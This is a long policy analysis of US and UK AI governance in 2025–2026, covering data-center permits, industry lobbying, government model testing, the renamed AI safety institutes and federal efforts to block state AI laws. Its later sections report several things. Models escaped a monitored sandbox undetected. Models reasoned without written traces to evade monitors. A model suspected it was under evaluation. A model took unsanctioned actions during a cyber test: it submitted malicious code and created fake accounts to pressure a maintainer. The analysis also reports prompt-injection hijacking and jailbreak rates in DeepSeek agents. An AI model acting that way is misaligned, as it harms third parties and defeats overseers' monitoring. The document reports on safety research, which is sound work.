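On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order on data center permits and revoked Biden's order on federal land. The new order covers, among others, projects that need more than 100 megawatts or involve at least $500 million of investment. It directs agencies to find more "categorical exclusions", types of project that can skip a detailed environmental review because they normally do little harm. It also presumes that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not by itself make a federal review necessary. The plan also proposes a nationwide water permit that would let developers build without first notifying the government.

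The environmental duties at stake protect rivers, air and people living nearby. They do not cover harm from AI systems, so a data center could pass the strictest environmental review and still be used to train a dangerous model. But the security argument had more effect here than in the oil campaign, because the administration used a declared emergency to shorten legal procedures.

Two facts suggest that security was not the only motive. First, the emergency order's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar power, although solar panels and batteries made up most of the generating capacity added to the American grid in 2024. The plan also favors "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on at any time. That preference is reasonable for computers that run all night, but a government that feared losing a race over electricity would also want the plants that companies can build fastest.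 Second, most data centers stand on private land and need state and local permits, which the federal orders do not replace. Developers also wait for grid connections, turbines and transformers, so shorter federal reviews reduce only part of the delay.

### What companies and campaigners asked for

The White House invited comments on the plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. AI companies emphasized foreign competition. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's reference to a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

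OpenAI and Google both wanted federal law to override state AI rules, and they wanted legal freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI proposed that companies work with the government voluntarily in exchange for relief from state laws. Anthropic put more emphasis on risk, asking the government to keep testing models for national security dangers, tighten export controls on chips and help AI companies guard against theft. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

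Civil society groups asked for different things. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on systems that people might be unable to control. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted continued work on standards at NIST and safeguards on the government's own use of AI. In July more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and other groups announced a rival "People's AI Action Plan", saying that technology and oil lobbyists should not write the rules.

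| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Not included, but agencies may withhold some funds |
| Allow training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Not included |
| Test models for security risks | Anthropic, and OpenAI as part of a voluntary partnership | Included, without a duty on developers |
| Tighten chip export controls | Anthropic | Better enforcement, location checks and controls on more manufacturing parts |
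| Speed up permits and power supply | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Included, without Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target |
| Require off-switches and pause uncontrollable systems | Future of Life Institute | Not included |

The plan matched the companies' requests more closely than the campaigners', but that does not prove the companies influenced it. Trump had declared the energy emergency before the White House asked for comments, so the companies were partly requesting what he already wanted. The government had also been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements signed in 2024. Anthropic's request for more testing may have helped protect that work, or the administration may have kept it for its own reasons. Letters or drafts showing a change after a company objected would be better evidence of influence.

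OpenAI and Google had money, access and an argument about competition with China, but their requests for the Action Plan to override state laws and settle the copyright question failed. Trump took their side on copyright in a speech the day the plan was released, so the omission did not mean that he disagreed with them.

### Testing returns in 2026

In 2026 the administration returned to testing. CIO Dive attributes this "striking about-face" to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an order in May and invited leading AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it.

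That draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model. Technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought this was too long, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), allows up to 30 days. The two versions were otherwise nearly identical, so the shorter review period is clearer evidence of industry pressure than any of the matches with the Action Plan. Companies and their allies won this change during the months when officials were most worried about AI hacking.

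Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or approval.

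Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2026 order both treat AI models as a matter of national security. Biden's order required reports from companies whose models passed a public threshold, and its definition of danger included biological weapons and loss of human control. Trump's order provides for direct government access to the model, which can reveal more than a company's own report. But participation is voluntary, the threshold is secret, and the test covers only cyber capabilities.

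The program's obvious weakness is that a major developer can decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late June, OpenAI and Google were submitting models and the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Companies may have felt less free to refuse than the order implies. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This power gives the government considerable influence over a nominally voluntary program, although companies and the public cannot know in advance when it will step in.

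The administration finished the details of the program in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help people cheat on it. But keeping the whole framework secret prevents Congress and outside researchers from judging whether 30 days is enough.

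On September 29 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the administration announced an accord with the industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Energy policy changed too, as voters began to blame data centers for higher electricity bills. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, to hold an auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants. In March several of the largest companies signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of the power their data centers need. The administration still wanted fast construction, but it could no longer rely on competition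 with China to persuade households to pay for it.

The coalition behind the Action Plan included White House officials and AI developers, whose interests overlapped with those of power companies. They argued that the United States had to lead in AI, and build the power plants to support it, to stay ahead of China. The duty to report safety tests ended, government testing continued on a voluntary basis, DNA screening became stricter on paper, and environmental reviews became shorter. The security argument explains fairly well which research and testing survived, but not why Trump revoked the reporting duty, which had its own security justification and which Republicans had promised to repeal for other reasons. Fear of AI hacking best explains the return to testing in 2026.

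## The American and British AI safety institutes after their renaming

CAISI, a small office within NIST, does much of the AI testing that the Trump administration kept. Its larger British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the UK government's science department. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and both called them the AI Safety Institute. Britain changed "safety" to "security" in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June. Comparing the institutes' work before and after the renaming can show whether security language changed what they did or only how officials described it.

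### What the new names changed

According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the British institute originally aimed to tackle dangers such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. The government also promised in 2023 that it would study social harms such as bias and misinformation.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. It announces a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech",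 though Kyle said its work "won't change".

Kyle reconciled these claims in a written statement to Parliament, saying that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament). In another passage, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control therefore remained in the institute's remit, although the press release did not mention it.

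The American institute also began with a broad remit, which included guidance on safety and security testing and on authenticating AI-generated content. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but made national security CAISI's main reason for testing models. Carvao (2025) called the statement's language "somewhat contradictory".

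| Subject | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Newly added team | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Kept | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Tests of models "wherever they come from" | Newly added comparisons with adversaries' models |
| Other countries' AI rules | Not mentioned | Newly added task of opposing "burdensome" ones |
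| Power to compel developers | None before or after | None before or after |

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which could exclude dangers that experts expect but nobody has yet observed. In mid-2025 an official could easily have counted loss of control among those unobserved dangers. CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation is industrial policy, and it could require CAISI to oppose a foreign rule that its own tests showed was sensible.

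Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. The American institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. Britain's AISI has similar voluntary arrangements, including an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and one with Microsoft from May 2026. No statute establishes CAISI, although members of Congress have proposed bills that would.

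The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. AISI designs and publishes its own tests, although companies decide whether it can test their unreleased models.

### Money and staff

Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the American institute in fiscal 2024. The two institutes therefore differed widely in size before they were renamed, but these figures are too early to show the renaming's effect.

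In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs with outside partners, announced 60 research grants and total funding of £27 million. This funding is more than three times what Congress gave the whole American institute in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the American center as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

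### What the institutes published

AISI's blog lists 25 posts from the year before its renaming and about 70 from the renaming to late October 2026. The American record is thinner. NIST lists draft guidance on misuse from before the American institute was renamed, and evaluations of Chinese models and work on measurement from afterward.

| Type of work | UK before | UK after | US before | US after |
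|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber, chemical and biological tests | More of the same, plus fraud and ways around safeguards | Draft guidance, and joint tests with the UK | Tests of cyber abilities and security flaws |
| Loss of control and alignment | Early work on safety cases | Self-replication, sabotage, sandbox escape and monitoring | Little | Little |
| Societal harms | A study of humanlike AI, and research grants | Persuasion, voter information, flattery and workplace effects | Guidance on AI-generated content | Propaganda in Chinese models |
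| Chinese models | None listed | Cyber tests, one joint with CAISI | None listed | DeepSeek, and the joint test |

Loss of control and alignment were the main subject of two or three AISI posts before the renaming and at least 15 after it, an increase from roughly a tenth of all posts to a fifth or more. Posts vary in length and importance, so the count is only a rough guide to how researchers spent their time. Better AI agents probably explain more of the increase than the new name does, since researchers can test for sabotage more easily in models capable of attempting it.

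AISI also continued its work on AI's effects on society after the renaming. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, and whether the phrasing of questions makes models flatter their users. It had never published much on bias. No post title on its list mentions bias, before or after the change, but its early findings in February 2024 did mention racially biased output, so Kyle overstated the continuity.

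The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, and others who feared a move from safety to national security. The government did drop bias as a topic, but AISI gave up little existing research, and any further government work on bias would have to come from other bodies.

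### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

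Two of the tests are directly relevant to safety. One measured how often malicious instructions diverted an AI agent from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment. In the other test, researchers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

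These differences are large and matter to any company choosing a model, whatever its nationality. But CAISI's evaluation included no models from European or other Chinese developers, so the results are good evidence about DeepSeek but weak evidence about Chinese AI in general.

Much of the rest of the evaluation is about competition. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance, although this shows only that a cheaper American option existed. CAISI also tracked downloads and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

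The new mandate clearly changed the work in this case. An office instructed to assess "the state of international AI competition" has reason to evaluate prices and market adoption, which would have been an odd project for a safety institute. The change added real security tests, but it also gave the government a reason to publicize results that favored American companies.

AISI has evaluated Chinese models more narrowly. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it trailed the best American models. These tests measure how soon anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities, which matters whichever country the model comes from.

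### AISI's report on monitoring

On December 2, 2026, AISI published a study of how well AI agents can be monitored. Developers cannot guarantee that their agents will behave, so they often use one model to watch another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to stop harm before it happens (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

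A monitor can learn little from written reasoning if the model does not need to write anything down. In a study covered by the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), researchers therefore gave models mathematics problems without letting them show their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

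In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can access. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result still matters because a monitor has to catch the models that do try to escape.

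In 96% of cases in a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behavior harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere, but it does not prove that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. AISI concluded that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehavior takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

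AISI had already had an alignment failure in its own cyber tests. In July 2026 it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left internet access on to give the model a real attacker's tools. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

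The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. It also added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, then resumed most of its work around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident shows that the distinction between safety and security can mean little in practice. AISI was testing whether a model could help a human attacker, and the model itself carried out an attack nobody had asked for. Loss of control had also become a demonstrable risk in Lutnick's sense.

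On November 29, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute thought it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually improve itself without human involvement. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The letter shows that the institute still paid attention to loss of control after its renaming.

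### Does defense work lower the standard?

Some critics worry more about how the military will use AI than about dropped topics. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, took AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the British government was turning toward military uses of frontier models. It warned that security flaws in these models could themselves threaten national security.

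Two of its researchers, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), developed the argument further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from the safety engineering principle that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can call a system safe. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks people already accept. Starr thought engineers should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. American regulators continued to set such limits during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

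No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have set their own, citing an arms race with China and speculative dangers to human survival. These groups still use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", but no longer require evidence that a system meets an agreed limit. Armed forces could then adopt a model that would fail the standards for their other equipment, and an adversary could exploit its flaws. The weaker standards, which officials had justified on security grounds, would leave the country less secure.

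Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. The highway bill's proposed rule for driverless trucks would not satisfy them, because it compares the trucks with human drivers.

The two institutes' published work supports part of this criticism. CAISI showed that American models were much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's, but did not say whether the American models' 8% response rate to malicious requests was acceptable in a weapons system or a hospital. AISI did not set a pass mark for its monitoring results either. It lists three posts on safety cases from the six months before the renaming and only one from the 20 months after it.

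There is much less evidence that the renaming lowered military standards. AISI agreed with the defence laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI, which is different from approving it for use. Defense ministries set their own equipment standards, and neither institute can waive them. If anything, the monitoring report gives a cautious general more reasons to delay deployment. But AISI's list includes no tests of military systems. If the institutes run such tests in secret, outsiders cannot know what standard they apply.

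### Did the new names protect the institutes?

Defenders of the change argue that it let the institutes keep doing useful work under governments that had lost patience with AI safety. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the American institute's core mission continued under a new name, and credited support from both parties, industry and the public.

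The American institute needed protection. Trump had revoked the order that gave it much of its work, its director left in February 2025, and NIST was preparing layoffs. Seven weeks after the renaming, the Action Plan gave CAISI a long list of new tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two serious security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, so the center still had useful access to companies' systems. However, no published document shows that officials would have closed the institute if it had kept its old name.

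By November 2026 the American center's position looked weaker. It had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center had also stopped publishing its research. The White House might act faster on test results that it receives directly. But the White House is also promoting the industry, and outsiders cannot tell whether political pressure affects tests they don't see.

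The British government may have renamed its institute to reassure Washington, since Kyle announced the new name days after US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. AISI had tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, before the change. It still had such access in late 2026 and had added partners, so the new name did no visible harm to its relations with developers. It is impossible to tell whether the name helped, because the same companies had already cooperated with AISI when it was called a safety institute.

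The two countries made similar changes within four months of each other, but the results differed. AISI expanded its public work on loss of control, while CAISI turned to foreign competition and then stopped publishing. A change of name cannot explain both outcomes. AISI had more money and staff, and its government continued to value published research.

The coalition behind the renamed institutes consisted of technology and commerce officials, security agencies and AI developers, with some support from safety advocates. They argued that governments needed to understand AI's threats to national security, and the Americans added that testing should help domestic companies compete. The institutes had no mandatory safety provisions to lose, but Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit, and the American center became much less open. The security argument explains the tests of Chinese models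 and the new work on crime, but not why loss-of-control research grew in Britain or why the American center stopped publishing.

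## The attempts to block state AI laws

CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so most binding American rules on AI come from the states. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a Multistate.ai count in S&P Global. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026. The two trackers may define an AI law differently, but the number is growing. The laws cover election deepfakes, sexual images, chatbots for children, automated decisions about jobs and loans, and the safety of the most powerful models.

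Republicans in Washington have tried to stop these laws in three ways: a budget bill, the annual defense bill and an executive order.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a similar pause a year earlier. Congress had set a precedent in 1998, when it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It later renewed that ban several times and then made it permanent.

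The text that the House passed on May 22 would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot for fraud, but it could not have fined the chatbot's developer for failing to publish a safety plan. The bill set no federal safety standard to replace the state ones.

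The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill, so the result is very weak evidence of support for the moratorium.

Senate Republican leaders were trying to pass the moratorium through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way, and a plain ban on state laws does not. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. The bill would add $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states bring fast internet to places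 without it, and a state that wanted a share would have to pause its AI laws.

Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million per state, which California could easily have refused. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put the BEAD program's full $42.45 billion at risk. Cruz denied this. If she was right, the clause was much closer to the House's ban than the $500 million figure suggested.

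On June 29 Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The pause would last five years, and states could keep laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. The last exception mattered locally to Blackburn because Tennessee had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. But a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law that makes chatbot companies check their users' ages is bound to burden them, and child safety groups feared that the exception would protect very little. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

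Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes the result to objections from both parties and from Republican governors about child safety and states' rights. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose once Blackburn opposed it, and even Cruz voted to remove his own clause.

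### The defense bill

Supporters tried again in November 2025 with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to it. On November 18 President Trump asked Congress to create one federal standard, in the NDAA or in a separate bill, and warned that China would otherwise catch up. The next day a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked (Broadband Breakfast, *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation*, 2025), which showed legislators what Trump might do if they failed to act.

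The argument that state AI laws endanger national security fit the NDAA, a defense bill, better than it had fit the budget bill. But getting enough votes was harder, because the NDAA normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans held only 53 seats.

House leaders never published a text, so opponents had to argue against what they expected it to contain. On November 25 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general asked Congress to leave preemption out. Republican governors objected too, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. On December 2 Scalise said leaders would look for another bill, and the NDAA became law without the clause.

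### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, the day after the House passed the defense bill. The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and says that companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. It then makes three complaints about state laws, of which only the first has much to do with speed: they create 50 different sets of rules, they force "ideological bias" into models, and they sometimes regulate business in other states.

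A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. It creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It tells the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" laws and to deny states with listed laws some of their BEAD money. Other agencies must consider whether they can make discretionary grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money.

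Two independent regulators also have tasks. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrides state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

Finally, the order requires White House advisers to draft a federal law to preempt conflicting state laws. The draft may not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchases and use of AI. These exceptions met some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But they limit only the proposed legislation, and the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

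| Attempt | What would happen to state AI laws | Main exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | General laws, criminal laws, laws that help deployment | Passed the House |
| Senate version, June 2025 | A pause in states that take new broadband money | Broadly similar | Replaced by the compromise |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise | The same for five years | Child safety, likeness and deception laws, unless too burdensome for AI | Collapsed in a day, and the Senate removed the moratorium |
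| Defense bill, late 2025 | Leaders published no text | Unknown | Left out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding threats, but no direct preemption | Child safety, data centers and state procurement, in proposed legislation only | In force |

### The order after a year

By December 2026 the order had produced one proposed law, one proposed policy statement and two interventions in court, none of which had overturned a state AI law.

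| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create the litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Done |
| List "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Missed |
| Explain when FTC law overrides state law | March 11 | Proposed on July 1 |
| Begin work on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting on the list |
| Recommend legislation | None | Published on March 20, not enacted |

The Commerce Department had still not released its list that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay mattered because, under the order, the list determines which states lose broadband money, and the deadline for the reporting standard is counted from the date the list is published.

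*New BEAD*, an article on the industry blog POTs and PANs, says more than $20 billion was left over after states had paid for new connections. News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* reports that New Mexico was waiting for $293 million, about 43% of its BEAD funding, and checking whether its laws might cost it the money. This is some evidence that the threat reached state officials. But many people expected states to lose this money anyway, according to Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations*, and a state has little reason to repeal a law for money it does not expect to receive.

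The White House's legislative recommendation called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress has not adopted it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the leading one as Democrats prepare to take over the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than that bill.

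### Colorado's law

Colorado is the only state the order names. Its 2024 law was the first broad American statute on algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system puts people at a disadvantage because of traits such as race or sex. The law covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to assess the risk of discrimination and reduce it.

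Elon Musk's company xAI sued to invalidate Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the law forced companies to consider race and sex by requiring them to prevent unintended differences between groups, and also allowed some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

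This claim did not mention China. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the case by saying that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI". Jenner & Block note that the department's complaint also did not mention effects on other states, even though the order had listed interstate commerce as a ground for lawsuits. That ground may be weak, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although almost all the affected farms were in other states.

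Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. The court never had to rule on the original law because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and through 2029 companies get a chance to correct a violation before they pay a penalty. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

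The federal intervention probably made Colorado's legislators more willing to weaken the law, but they had other reasons. Companies had fought the law since 2024, Polis had signed it with reservations, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Legislators also had little time before it was due to take effect on June 30. Without drafts that changed in response to the lawsuit, there is no good way to tell how much each pressure mattered.

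The dispute continues even though Colorado's law has changed. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October while the attorney general wrote detailed rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the FTC's July proposal used Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law as its example after the state had already repealed it. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

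### Minnesota and the other states

The administration has so far done worse in Minnesota, which banned tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued on free speech grounds and that the Justice Department supported the company.

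On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and faced no irreparable harm. He also wrote that Minnesota had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Because the ruling was based largely on xAI's delay, it leaves the free speech question open. xAI has appealed.

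This case is also hard to reconcile with the argument for winning a race, because an American company that stops generating fake nude pictures does not fall behind China in any way that matters to national security.

Other states have continued to regulate AI. Connecticut now requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). In October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. They relied on existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Even the House's moratorium would probably have allowed these suits,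 because it exempted laws that don't apply specifically to AI.

The order may still have discouraged some states from passing new laws. Bills that legislators decided not to introduce are hard to count, so the 280 laws of 2026 show only that the threat did not stop state legislation in general.

### The two alliances

OpenAI and Google asked the White House to override state laws in March 2025, two months before the House produced its moratorium. Meta also supported federal preemption, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments in AI startups gave it a direct interest in lower compliance costs. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

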